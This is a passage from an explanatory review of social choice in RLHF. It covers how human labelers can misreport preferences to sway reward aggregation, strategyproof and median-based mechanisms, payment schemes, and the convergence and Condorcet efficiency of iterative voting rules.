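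Their simplest example has two labelers and two features, which we can think of as detail and warnings. One labeler cares only about detail and the other only about warnings. A balanced answer has half a unit of each feature, while a detailed answer has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warnings. A method that maximises total reward chooses the balanced answer, by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warnings as much as she likes detail, the balanced answer's total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses the detailed answer, which raises her true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie can defeat MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the worst-off labeler's reward, because it makes her appear to be the worst off under the balanced answer.

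A single liar can do far more damage than this. In another of their constructions, everyone except the liar wants the same output, which contains plenty of the one feature they value. A second output contains a tiny amount of what the liar wants and a lot of a feature nobody cares about. She claims to care about that irrelevant feature as strongly as the model allows, and the method switches to the second output, which costs the others almost everything they value and gives her almost nothing. However, the construction requires the honest labelers to have weak preferences. With 25 labelers, each honest labeler's preference has only 1/24 of the maximum strength, so one extreme claim can outweigh all of them together.

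### What a guarantee against lying costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, a fully strategyproof method achieves in the worst case only 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of labelers. With 25 labelers that is 4 percent, and collecting more data does not improve it.

The proof turns a voting problem into an RLHF problem. Each labeler values her first choice at 1, her second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof RLHF method that doesn't use chance then acts as a strategyproof voting rule, so either it has a dictator or it only chooses between two outputs. Suppose it has a dictator, and the other 24 labelers all rank her second choice first and her first choice last. The method still picks her first choice, which is worth almost nothing to the others, even though she values her second choice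 almost as much. A method limited to two outputs fails when both are worth almost nothing to everybody.

The argument about methods that use chance is weaker, at least in the March 2025 version. It covers dictators and two-option rules but omits other rules that use only one voter's ballot, such as choosing at random between her top two outputs. In the proof's example, where all the labelers have the same second choice, that rule achieves about half the best reward. Moving the shared choice much further down everyone's list seems to restore the bound, but this requires many more outputs.

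The worst case is also far from typical. Suppose everyone in the painkiller example values her first choice at 1, her second at 0.5 and her third at 0. Random dictatorship then achieves about 89 percent of the best total, because most people's first or second choice is likely to come up. Its weakness is that it never chooses a compromise that is nobody's first choice, even if 25 people with different favourites all share it as a second choice and like it almost as much.

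### Medians

If people's preferences are restricted in the right way, a rule can have no dictator and still give no one a reason to misreport. Suppose the only question is how long an answer should be, and five people want 50, 80, 120, 200 and 400 words. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that on either side of her ideal, each person prefers lengths closer to it. If the rule picks the median report, the answer has 120 words. The person who wants 400 could report 1,000, but the median would stay at 120. She can move it only by reporting less than 120, which would make the answer shorter. If the rule took the average instead, she could report 1,550 and get the 400 words she wants.

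The median is also the Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, so choosing it prevents manipulation without giving up the Condorcet winner. But everyone has to see the options as lying along the same line. The three painkiller answers can't be arranged that way, because the middle of three options on a line is never anyone's last choice, and each answer is last on somebody's ballot.

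Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to many features with a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from her own comparisons.
2. Find the range of weights that fits each labeler's data reasonably well.
3. Take the median across labelers for each feature separately, considering every combination of weights within those ranges.
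4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

They assume that the system can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others. Then only the sign of each median matters, because the system will provide as much of a feature as possible if its median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. Someone who wants more of a feature already counts towards a positive median, and exaggerating adds nothing. With perfect estimates, no labeler can gain by lying. With real data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, which leaves a small incentive to misreport. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most a constant times

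κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features and κ is larger when a labeler's comparisons tell us less about some of the policies the system could adopt. If everyone is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

√(d log(k/δ) / k) + k κ* √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* is the corresponding measure for the best policy alone. The same bound holds if labelers exaggerate without changing the sign of any weight, which actually helps the method estimate the signs correctly.

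These guarantees are less useful than they look. Ignoring constants, the first term of the second bound is small only if there are many more labelers than features, and language models can have thousands of features. The second term contains a factor of k, so if the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same size. The independence assumption is also hard to accept for written answers, since adding warnings makes an answer longer.

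The first term has a deeper problem. The proof in the March 2025 version treats the median as approaching the average as more labelers join. This is true if people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60 percent of people give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40 percent give it −3. The average is −0.6, so the system should avoid the feature, but the median stays at 1 however many people take part. The method resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, even when they report it honestly. That version reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often this would matter on real feedback.

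### Payments and shared work

Another approach is to make lying expensive. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asks annotators to divide 100 percent among the possible answers instead of picking one. In the paper's example, one annotator gives the first of two answers 60 percent and everyone else gives it 20 percent. The pooling rule takes the lowest figure that anyone gave each answer and rescales these figures to total 100 percent, so the first answer gets one third. If the first annotator instead claims about 87 percent, that answer gets the 60 percent she wanted.

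Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The developer chooses the pooled opinion closest overall to the reported ones. Each annotator then pays for the harm she does to the others, measured by how much further the pooled opinion is from theirs than it would have been without her. Her own dissatisfaction plus this charge equals everyone's total dissatisfaction, minus an amount she cannot influence. Since the rule minimises that total when she is honest, she has no reason to lie.

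If we treat rewards as money, the two labelers who disagree about warnings show how the charges work. When the first labeler lies, she gains 0.25 from the detailed answer. But without her the second labeler would have had 0.5, and now he has nothing, so she pays 0.5 and ends up worse off. Even if both tell the truth, the second labeler pays 0.25, because without him the first would have had the detailed answer.

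The mechanism assumes that everyone's preferences translate into money in the same way, but a fixed charge deters a rich annotator less than a poor one. Several annotators can also still gain by coordinating their reports. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes, or that a company could adjust what it pays annotators. They tested personalised reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, but did not test the charges. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan design incentives for effort as well as honesty, because an annotator who clicks without reading also produces misleading labels.

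A mechanism can also discourage lying without payments. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) considers an AI system that learns what several people want by watching them work and then helps them. It shows that honesty can be each person's best strategy if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions, a condition it calls "collegial". If someone does 90 tasks herself and the assistant then does ten, she would have to use some of her 90 tasks on things she doesn't want to mislead it about only ten. The mechanism has no dictator and can choose among more than two outcomes. Ordinary RLHF does not meet the condition, because an annotator loses nothing by clicking the wrong answer. A system that learned from how people do their own work would come closer.

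### Rules that are hard to manipulate

Some voting rules make a successful lie hard to find. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that deciding whether one voter can manipulate STV is NP-hard when the number of options can grow. Under the Borda count, one voter can find her best lie quickly, but the problem is NP-hard for two voters working together.

NP-hardness gives little protection in practice, because it concerns the worst case and a manipulator needs only a method that works in her own. With three options, she has only six rankings to try. Not knowing other people's ballots is probably a bigger obstacle, since the two people in the Borda example needed to know that C led A by two points. A developer who publishes the voting rule can therefore make precise manipulation harder by keeping the running totals private, though people can still exaggerate all their preferences without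 knowing the totals.

### Changing the values before the vote

Even a strategyproof rule can only aggregate the views of the people it consults. Suppose someone who wants A to win under the Borda count recruits two more annotators who honestly rank the answers A, C, B. A and C then have 30 points each and A wins the tie, the same result as when two annotators lie.

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) uses "manipulation" in this wider sense, for any action that shifts society's combined values in a direction that suits whoever takes it. He distinguishes between manipulating who counts, how their values are measured and how those values are combined. The system's designers can influence all three. For example, they might count only likely allies, ask loaded questions or group voters to favour one side, as in gerrymandering. Outsiders might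 hack the system or deceive its designers.

Such choices are hard to detect because several designs can be ethically defensible, and, as Baum argues, a designer can pick a defensible one for a bad reason. For example, a designer who privately wants the short painkiller answer could choose plurality and praise its simplicity.

Once the design is fixed, people can still change the population or its values. Baum's examples from political history include voter suppression, disinformation, forced assimilation and genocide. He notes that a system that counts only living people would treat the survivors of a mass killing as the whole of society. If AI systems ever had votes, someone could also copy them in large numbers.

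Baum thinks manipulation calls for some response, but he wouldn't prevent every attempt to change people's values, because teaching and honest argument also change them. He proposes three grounds for judging a manipulation: whether an existing collective decision supports or forbids it, whether it improves the way the system counts people's values, and whether an independent ethical theory approves of it. The campaign for women's suffrage passes the second test. The standard cannot come entirely from the vote, since the manipulation may already have changed the result. His practical suggestions include law enforcement, public education and diplomacy. He also considers limiting what the vote can decide. For example, a system could aim mainly at people's welfare and follow their collective choice only where doing so would not reduce welfare much.

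This last remedy shifts part of the problem to whoever defines welfare, and Baum accepts that designers can manipulate any ethical framework. He recommends monitoring developments and acting when needed, since AI systems based on social choice are uncommon and mostly used for research. This advice is less convincing. His description is true of systems that hold explicit votes, but ordinary reward-model training already combines people's preferences, so decisions about whom to recruit and what to ask them already affect widely used systems.

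### Do annotators actually misreport?

None of the studies of strategic labelling above measures how often real annotators lie to influence a model, so they don't show how large the problem is in RLHF, but two give plausible reasons for concern. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe hypothetical labelers who promote their own political narratives, and Park and colleagues point to online ratings, where people may give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view.

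Studies of bad labels also do not settle whether people misreport deliberately. Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, found substantial noise in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a public collection of human comparisons, and removing the labels they identified as wrong improved training. But a wrong label may come from haste, confusion or a lie. Ghafouri and colleagues describe people without settled preferences, who can give unreliable answers without misreporting anything.

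Paid annotators often have little reason to lie. Many will never use the finished system, each supplies a tiny part of the data, and few know how the developer combines their labels. Their employer may also check their labels against other people's, which rewards agreement more than strategic misreporting. Organised groups with a stake in the outcome have a much stronger motive. In the university-course chatbot, for example, each of the eight institutions has an obvious reason to overstate its case. Manipulation is therefore more likely when developers invite stakeholders to take part, as many advocates of social choice recommend, than when they hire annotators.

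A developer could test whether false labels come from strategy or carelessness by giving two randomly chosen groups the same comparisons and telling only one group that its labels will shape an assistant its members will use. Strategic labels should be more common in that group, especially in comparisons between the strongest rival to a labeller's favoured answer and a weak alternative. Careless errors should not be more common there, and might be rarer because the stakes are higher. To identify false labels, the developer would also need a measure of what people really prefer, such as which answers they choose for their own use when nobody is collecting votes.

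## Iterative voting: revising ballots until nobody wants to change

A developer who cannot stop people from voting strategically could let them do it openly. In iterative voting, people see the current result and revise their ballots one at a time. The process usually runs as follows:

1. Everyone votes honestly, and the voting rule picks a provisional winner.
2. One person who can get a better result by changing her ballot does so. She gives her best response, which is the ballot that gets her the best outcome she can reach while all other ballots stay fixed.
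3. The rule picks a new provisional winner, and another person may change her ballot.
4. The process stops when nobody can gain by changing her ballot alone.

Grandi and colleagues compare iterative voting to Doodle, a website where people choose a meeting time and can change their votes at any point, and to a series of opinion polls before an election.

In some other procedures with several rounds, voters never revise their ballots. Under STV, for example, each voter submits only one ranking. In sequential voting, as Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues (2019) explain in *Lie on the Fly*, people vote in turn and can react to earlier votes, but they cannot change their own.

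The final ballots in iterative voting form a Nash equilibrium, but the winner can still be the option most voters like least. If all 25 people in the painkiller example voted for B, the short answer without warnings, that would also be an equilibrium because no single person could change the result, even though 13 of them rank B last. The outcome therefore depends on the starting ballots and the order in which people revise them.

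### The painkiller question under plurality

With honest votes, A has 8, B has 9 and C has 8, so B is the provisional winner. Any one of the 13 people who rank B last can change the winner by switching their vote from A to C or from C to A, because A and C are each one vote behind B and both win ties with B.

Suppose one of the five people who rank the options C, A, B moves first. Her best response is to vote for A, the manipulation from the previous section. Someone who ranks them C, B, A then responds by voting for B. C's supporters keep switching away from C in this way.

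| Move | Ranking of the person moving | New vote | A | B | C | Provisional winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 8 | 9 | 8 | B |
| 1 | C, A, B | A | 9 | 9 | 7 | A |
| 2 | C, B, A | B | 9 | 10 | 6 | B |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | 10 | 10 | 5 | A |
| 4 | C, B, A | B | 10 | 11 | 4 | B |
| 5 | C, A, B | A | 11 | 11 | 3 | A |
| 6 | C, B, A | B | 11 | 12 | 2 | B |
| 7 | C, A, B | A | 12 | 12 | 1 | A |

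The process stops here, and A, the Condorcet winner, wins the tie with B.

If one of the eight people who rank the options A, C, B moves first, she switches her vote to C. The totals become A 7, B 9 and C 9, and C wins the tie. No single voter can then get a result they prefer by changing their ballot, so the process stops after one move, even though a majority prefers A to C.

If we pick the first person to move at random from the 13 who can gain, C wins with probability 8/13 (about 62 percent) and otherwise A wins. Either would beat B in a majority vote, but the process does not reliably find the Condorcet winner. In *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*, Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2010) ask whether an organiser could order the voters so that a particular option wins. In this example, the organiser could make either A or C win.

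The example also casts doubt on the assumption that people think only about the immediate result. The eight people who rank the options A, C, B would get A if they waited for one of the five who rank them C, A, B to change their ballot. The five would get C if they waited for one of the eight to do so. If both groups wait, B wins, which is the worst result for all 13.

With a fixed order of moves, a computer could collect everyone's rankings and run the process. Meir and colleagues point out that this amounts to a new voting rule, which people can still manipulate, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies. Suppose the first person in the order ranks the options A, C, B and the second ranks them C, A, B. If the first person reports A, B, C instead, the computer finds no useful move for her and switches the second person's vote to A, so the first person gets A instead of C.

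### Options that start too far behind

When iterative plurality voting starts from honest ballots, an option can win only if it starts tied with the leader or one vote behind. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) notes that any option further behind never gains a vote, because no single voter can make it win.

This can leave the process stuck on a bad result. Suppose one of the three people who rank the options C, B, A comes to prefer B to C. The honest totals become A 8, B 10 and C 7. A is still the Condorcet winner, because she ranked it last both before and after the change, and B still loses to both other options. But B wins the vote, and nobody can change the result alone because A is two votes behind. Two people who rank the options C, A, B could elect A by switching together, but neither gains by switching first.

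This limit also prevents the process from electing an option with far fewer first places than the honest winner. That protects somewhat against absurd results, but only if first places measure an option's merit well, which they do not for B.

The average effect on welfare may be more favourable. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) reports that an earlier paper, *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021), found that iterating plurality improves average welfare despite poor results in the worst case. The original painkiller profile is consistent with that finding. With first, second and third choices worth 1, 0.5 and 0, as before, the total value is 10.5 for B, 13 for A and 14 for C.

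### When plurality always settles

Meir and colleagues proved that iterative plurality always stops, whatever ballots it starts from, under four conditions:

- People change their ballots one at a time.
- Every vote has the same weight.
- A fixed order of the options settles ties.
- Each person who changes her ballot votes for the best option that she can make the winner.

The proof relies on the fact that when a voter leaves a losing option to create a new winner, the option she left can never win again. After the first move in the table, C has 7 votes, and A and B have 9 each. One more vote would give C only 8, and even if that vote came from A or B, the other would still have 9. Later moves never reduce the winning score enough for C to win. Since each option has a limited number of votes to lose, the moves must eventually end.

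With m options and n voters, the process takes at most m²n² moves from any starting point, and at most mn if voters start with honest ballots. For the painkiller question, the limit from honest ballots is 75 moves, and the longer of the two paths took seven.

The four conditions matter, as an example with simultaneous revision shows. Suppose C has two fixed votes and loses all ties, one more voter ranks the options A, B, C, and another ranks them B, A, C. These two start by voting for A and B, so C wins by 2 to 1 to 1. Each can stop C by voting for the other's favourite, but if both switch at the same moment, they exchange votes and C still wins. They can repeat this forever. Research on simultaneous revision continues, for example in *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026).

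The guarantee that voters will eventually stop revising depends on equal weights, because three voters with weights of 1, 2 and 3 can return to their honest starting ballots after six moves and repeat the cycle. This complicates proposals to give some groups of stakeholders more weight than others. With random tie-breaking, the guarantee holds only if voters start with honest ballots. Meir and colleagues suggest drawing the tie-breaking order at random and announcing it before the vote, which treats the options equally and keeps the guarantee for any starting ballots.

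The last condition excludes a subtle kind of move. Suppose A has one fixed vote and wins all ties. Voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C and currently votes for B, while voter 2 ranks them C, B, A and votes for C. All three options have one vote, so A wins. The following moves then bring the voters back to where they began:

1. Voter 2 switches to B, and B wins.
2. Voter 1 switches to C, her last choice. This takes a vote from B and restores the three-way tie, so A wins.
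3. Voter 2 switches to C, and C wins.
4. Voter 1 switches back to B, and A wins the tie again.

Voter 1 gets the best available outcome each time, but she does it by weakening the leader instead of voting for the new winner. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016) calls a vote for the new winner a "direct reply" and proves that the process stops if voters make only direct replies, even if a voter could have elected an option she liked more.

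Meir and colleagues showed that the process may also never settle if people prefer to vote honestly whenever doing so makes no difference to the result. In the painkiller example, A and B have 10 votes each after move 3 in the table, and A wins. The person who switched from C to B can go back to C, because B is losing anyway. A then leads by 10 to 9, so one of the two people who switched from C to A can go back too, and A still wins the resulting tie. The totals are then the same as after move 1, and the same moves can begin again.

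### Other voting rules can cycle

Under Borda, approval of the top two, Copeland's rule and STV, everyone keeps their honest ballot in the painkiller vote, because no single person can gain by changing theirs. In other profiles, someone may gain by changing their ballot under these rules, and the process may then never end.

Lev and Rosenschein (2012) proved in *Convergence of Iterative Voting* that voting settles under one other rule, veto, where each person votes against one option and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. Whatever ballots people start with, they eventually stop changing them if everyone has equal weight, people move one at a time and respond by vetoing the current winner, and a fixed order breaks ties. According to *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, plurality and veto are the only scoring rules with such a guarantee.

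The Borda count can cycle under every tie-breaking rule. In Lev and Rosenschein's example, two voters choosing among four options return to their honest ballots after four moves. A Borda voter who moves the leader down her ballot also gives points to other options, which may let someone else elect one of them, whereas a changed plurality vote adds support to only one option. Rules that require each person to approve a fixed number of options can also cycle when that number is three or more.

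Even plurality can cycle if ties aren't broken by a single order of the options. Lev and Rosenschein give an example in which one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and another ranks them C, D, B, A. Each votes for one option, so the two options tie whenever the voters choose differently. Suppose the tie-breaking rule is cyclic, so that C beats A, B beats C, D beats B and A beats D. If both vote honestly, C wins. The first voter then switches to B, the second to D, the first back to A and the second back to C. Each switch produces a winner that the voter making it prefers, and the last one restores the honest votes, so the sequence can repeat.

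Copeland's rule can cycle even with a fixed tie-breaking order, as Grandi and colleagues showed with two voters and three options. The first voter's true ranking is C, B, A and the second's is A, C, B. Ties go to A first, then B, then C.

| Move | First voter's ballot | Second voter's ballot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C, B, A | A, C, B | C |
| Second voter changes | C, B, A | A, B, C | A |
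| First voter changes | B, C, A | A, B, C | B |
| Second voter changes | B, C, A | A, C, B | A |
| First voter changes | C, B, A | A, C, B | C |

At the start, both voters put C above B, and they disagree about every other pair. C therefore has one win and no losses. The second voter prefers A, so she moves B above C to make her ballot the reverse of the first voter's. Every pair is now tied, so all three options score zero and A wins on the tie-break.

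The first voter likes A least. She cannot make C win, because the second voter's ballot now ranks C last, but she can rank B above C, as the second voter does, which gives B one win and no losses. The second voter responds by reversing the first voter's new ballot, which makes A win again. The first voter then returns to her honest ballot, C wins, and both ballots are back where they started.

Results similar to Copeland's hold for other rules. In *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues (2017) examined the major rules that do not award points by position and found that none always settles under best responses.

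Meir and colleagues report that iterative voting almost always stops in simulations, even when no theorem guarantees it. They suspect that, in most cycles, some sequence of moves leads to an equilibrium even if others repeat forever. They proved this for plurality with random tie-breaking and equal weights. When such a sequence exists and the order of moves is random, so that every possible move has some chance of happening next, voting will eventually reach an equilibrium. A developer can also limit the number of rounds, but the result may then depend on when voting is cut off.

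### Repeated votes at a traffic light

A system can also poll people repeatedly without asking them to revise a ballot. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo's *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (2023) simulates a traffic light at a junction of two one-way roads. Every five seconds, the controller polls the approaching vehicles on whether to reduce the number of stops or the waiting time for everyone.

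A separate neural network for each objective estimates the value of giving either road a green light, and the controller rescales each network's two estimates to add up to 1. With majority voting, the controller follows the network for the more popular objective. With proportional voting, it weights the two networks by their shares of the vote. Suppose 60 percent of vehicles vote for fewer stops, and that network gives the first road 0.55 and the second 0.45. If the waiting-time network gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted totals are 0.37 and 0.63, so the second road gets the green light. The minority's objective prevails because its network's estimates for the two roads are much further apart. The size of that gap depends on the rescaling, however, and measuring waiting time in minutes instead of seconds would make it smaller.

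The network trained only to reduce stops never changed the light, which left one road waiting forever. The one trained only to reduce waiting changed it constantly and caused many stops. Both voting methods balanced the two goals, and proportional voting did better than majority voting in four of the six traffic conditions. But in light traffic, a fixed formula that multiplied the two measures beat proportional voting on both, so voting was not needed to avoid the extreme results.

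Each poll is a new decision about what the light does next, and by the following poll the traffic has changed and different vehicles may be voting. Nobody sees a provisional result and revises their ballot. The simulated vehicles kept fixed preferences and always voted honestly. Korecki and colleagues argue that honesty is safe with only two options, but a real driver at a red light might vote for whichever objective would turn her own light green.

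### Iterative local voting

In the traffic study, votes set the weights on two objectives. People could also set such weights by revising a shared proposal. For example, an assistant's objective might weight detail, caution and brevity, and those three weights define a point in three-dimensional space. There are infinitely many such points, so people cannot rank them all.

Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, propose showing the current point to one randomly chosen person at a time and asking her to move it to her favourite point nearby. Person number t can move it by at most r₀/t, where r₀ is the initial limit. These limits add up to infinity, so the point can travel any distance, but the steps eventually become too small for it to keep jumping around.

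A step can be limited in three ways. With a limit of 0.1, a person could change each weight by up to 0.1 (the L∞ limit), make changes that total at most 0.1 (L1), or move the point a straight-line distance of at most 0.1 (L2). Under the L2 limit, the person could change one weight by 0.1 or all three by about 0.058 each.

In theory, each limit leads to the point with the lowest average dissatisfaction if it matches the way people measure distance from their ideal.

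| Limit on each step | A person's dissatisfaction must equal |
|---|---|
| L∞: each weight separately | the sum of the gaps between the actual and ideal weights |
| L2: straight-line distance | the straight-line distance from her ideal |
| L1: total change | the largest gap on any one weight |

These results assume that everybody's dissatisfaction grows at the same rate. The procedure sets the size of the steps, so a person's move shows which direction she prefers but not how much she cares.

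More generally, if people judge each weight separately, the process under the L∞ limit converges to the median of their ideal values for each weight. If more people want a higher weight on caution than a lower one, their steps raise it on average until the two sides are equal in number. Unlike iterative voting with ballots, this process can end with almost everyone still wanting a change, as long as their changes cancel out.

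Taking the median of each weight separately can produce a bad overall objective. Suppose a third of users want the assistant to care only about detail, a third only about caution and a third only about brevity. For each weight, two thirds of users want zero, so all three medians are zero and the assistant has no objective left. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would prevent this, but raising one weight would then mean lowering another, so people could no longer judge each weight separately and the result about medians would not apply.

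Garg and colleagues tested the method with more than 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers adjusted four parts of the US federal budget: defence, healthcare, income tax, and a combined category for transport, science and education. Three separate groups of about 200 people tested each limit, and each group worked from two starting budgets. In pilot tests, the first few people had too much influence, so the researchers averaged ten responses before each update and reduced the step limit only about every 60 responses.

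Only the L∞ limit gave consistent results. All six runs quickly reached the same budget. Except on healthcare, that budget nearly matched the medians of the ideal budgets reported by another group. Under the L2 limit, the three groups settled on two different budgets. Under the L1 limit, even runs by the same people did not always end at the same budget.

The agreement under L∞ suggests people judged the budget items mostly separately. Adjusting existing budgets also had an advantage over stating ideal values directly, since people took longer to state one ideal budget than to adjust two existing ones, and they left many stated values at the slider's starting position. Yet many people moved an item only slightly when it was far from their stated ideal, which suggests they found a wide range of values acceptable.

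The experiment provides less evidence about strategic behaviour, because no real budget depended on the result. The last person to move does best by answering honestly, provided the system does not adjust her answer afterwards, but earlier participants can sometimes gain by misreporting. People could also trade votes, with one pushing for more caution in return for another's help on brevity. Garg and colleagues expect one person to have little influence in a large population, but leave such coordinated strategies to future work.

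## Restricted revisions and their effect on Condorcet efficiency

If voters can revise their ballots however they like, the process can go on forever under most voting rules. Grandi and colleagues therefore studied simpler kinds of revision, most of which provably come to an end, and measured whether they make a rule more likely to elect the Condorcet winner. The baseline for their results is how often each rule elects the Condorcet winner when everyone votes once and honestly.

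### One honest vote

William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn calculated many of the early figures in the 1970s. These figures depend on an assumption about how often each profile occurs, and two assumptions are standard. Under impartial culture, each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Under impartial anonymous culture, every way of dividing the voters among the rankings is equally likely. In a large electorate, impartial culture makes almost every contest nearly a tie, because each ranking gets about the same number of voters. Impartial anonymous culture also produces many lopsided profiles.

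With three options and a large electorate, plurality has a Condorcet efficiency of 88.1 percent under impartial anonymous culture, according to *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (2011). *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) reports that the best scoring rule reaches about 92.5 percent, only slightly more than the Borda count.

The differences between rules are larger with five options. In *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, Bruns and Ichim (2021) treated each profile as a point in a 119-dimensional space and measured the volume of the region where a rule elects the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner exists in 75.3 percent of these profiles. The table shows how often each rule elects it, with and without a final majority vote between the top two options.

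| Rule | One round | With a runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 61.4% | 83.2% |
| Borda count | 85.4% | 99.1% |
| Veto | 50.9% | 77.5% |

The Borda row is relevant to AI systems because ordinary reward-model training approximates a Borda count under idealised conditions. A developer who wanted the Condorcet winner could hold a majority vote between the two outputs with the highest rewards. For the painkiller question, those outputs are C (asking who will take the drug) and A (the full answer with warnings). A, the Condorcet winner, wins the vote 13 to 12.

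Other assumptions give very different figures. Accurate Democracy's web page *Different uses for voting* collects results from simulated elections, including some in which voters and options are points in space and each voter prefers the nearer options. Depending on the settings of these spatial simulations, efficiency ranges from 21 to 81 percent for plurality and from 34 to 97 percent for STV, but only from 84 to 94 percent for Borda.

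The way developers collect preferences also affects Condorcet efficiency. Gehrlein and Valognes, in *Condorcet Efficiency*, extended impartial culture to voters who are indifferent between some options. In their calculations for three options and a large electorate, every scoring rule had higher Condorcet efficiency when more voters were indifferent between two of the options. Forcing those voters to break their ties at random made a Condorcet winner less likely to exist and less likely to win. An annotation form without an "about the same" button forces people to break ties in this way.

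### Three simple moves

Grandi and colleagues wanted revisions that always end, are easy to work out and require little information about other people's ballots. They took the k-pragmatist move from earlier work by Annemieke Reijngoud and Ulle Endriss, and introduced two of their own, M1 and M2.

| Move | What the voter does | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| k-pragmatist | Moves her favourite among the k leading options to the top of her ballot | Which k options lead |
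| M1 | Moves her second choice to the top, unless her first or second choice is already winning | The current winner |
| M2 | Looks at the options above the current winner on her current ballot, and moves to the top the one she honestly likes best among those that would then win | The scores, for scoring rules |

For M2, voters need the result of every head-to-head contest under Copeland's rule and everyone's full ballots under STV.

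Under plurality, the painkiller vote starts with 8 votes for A, 9 for B (the short answer without warnings) and 8 for C. A wins its tie with C, so A and B lead. If everyone makes the 2-pragmatist move, the five people who rank the options C, A, B switch to A and the three who rank them C, B, A switch to B. A then wins by 13 to 12. This is the same as a runoff between the two leaders.

M1 gives a less predictable result. The 13 people who rank B last can move, but the eight who rank the options A, C, B would switch to C, and the five who rank them C, A, B would switch to A. In this vote, M2 allows the same moves as best responses, so it can also end with either A or C, depending on who moves first.

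The moves end for a different reason under each restriction. A k-pragmatist moves only once because the k leading options stay the same. A voter using M1 also moves only once, because her second choice is then already at the top, so 25 voters make at most 25 moves. M2 allows repeated moves, but a voter promotes only an option that is already above the current winner on her ballot. Her move therefore leaves the current winner's position on that ballot and its score unchanged, so a new winner must have a higher score, or the same score and a better place in the tie-breaking order. Scores have an upper limit, so the process must stop.

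The argument that M2 ends covers every scoring rule and Copeland's rule. In the Copeland cycle from the previous section, for example, the second voter began by moving B above the current winner, C, which M2 forbids. STV has no single score that keeps rising, and Grandi and colleagues have no proof that M2 ends under it. In their simulations of STV, M2 always ended when a Condorcet winner existed and the most frustrated voter moved first, but it did not always end when voters took turns.

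M1 and M2 also preserve some good properties of the original rule. If everyone ranks the same option first and the rule elects it, nobody has a reason to move. If the rule always elects the Condorcet winner, it still does so after any number of moves, because voters rearrange only the options they rank above the winner, which leaves the winner's head-to-head results unchanged.

The moves do not preserve the Pareto condition, as an example with two voters using M1 under plurality shows. The first ranks the options A, B, C and the second ranks them C, A, B. Ties go to B first, then C, then A.

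| Move | First voter's vote | Second voter's vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | C | C |
| First voter moves | B | C | B |
| Second voter moves | B | A | B |

B wins, although both voters prefer A to B. Under M1, voters abandon their first choice without checking whether anyone else is about to support it.

### The experiments

Grandi and colleagues generated 10,000 profiles for each experiment with an urn model. The urn starts with one copy of every possible ranking. A program draws a ranking as the first ballot and returns it with extra copies, so later voters are more likely to agree with earlier ones. One setting used no extra copies, which is known as impartial culture. In the other two, the second voter had a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of drawing one of the extra copies.

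One set of simulations had ten people choose among 25 options, as in a small Doodle poll, and another had 500 people choose among five options, as in an election. The next voter to change their vote was the one who had most often wanted to but had to wait.

Revision raised Condorcet efficiency for plurality, STV and the two rules that require people to approve exactly two or exactly three options. M2 raised it more than M1 in both situations. In an earlier version of the paper, Grandi and colleagues suggest this is because M1 can help the Condorcet winner only if someone ranks it second, whereas M2 can also promote an option from further down a ballot. Iterated STV did best, electing the Condorcet winner in almost 95 percent of cases.

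The Borda count was the exception. Grandi and colleagues do not explain why, but one likely reason is that a Borda voter who moves an option to the top takes a point from every option it passes, which may include the Condorcet winner. Under plurality, a voter who switches takes a vote only from the option she leaves. Because of this exception, the results are no reason to expect revision to help reward-model training.

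The gains were larger with ten voters and 25 options than with 500 voters and five options, where they were minimal. They were also larger under impartial culture than when voters had more similar preferences, because fewer voters have a reason to revise when they agree.

In slides from March 2013, Grandi and colleagues count how often people revised their ballots with M2 when 50 voters chose among five options.

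| Rule | Profiles with revisions, out of 10,000 | Average number of moves | Most moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2,902 | 11.8 | 27 |
| Approval of exactly two | 2,395 | 9.1 | 17 |
| Borda count | 1,961 | 8.1 | 31 |
| STV | 1,173 | 1.7 | 7 |

Revision can help only where somebody revises, so it could raise STV's efficiency in this setting by at most about 12 percentage points.

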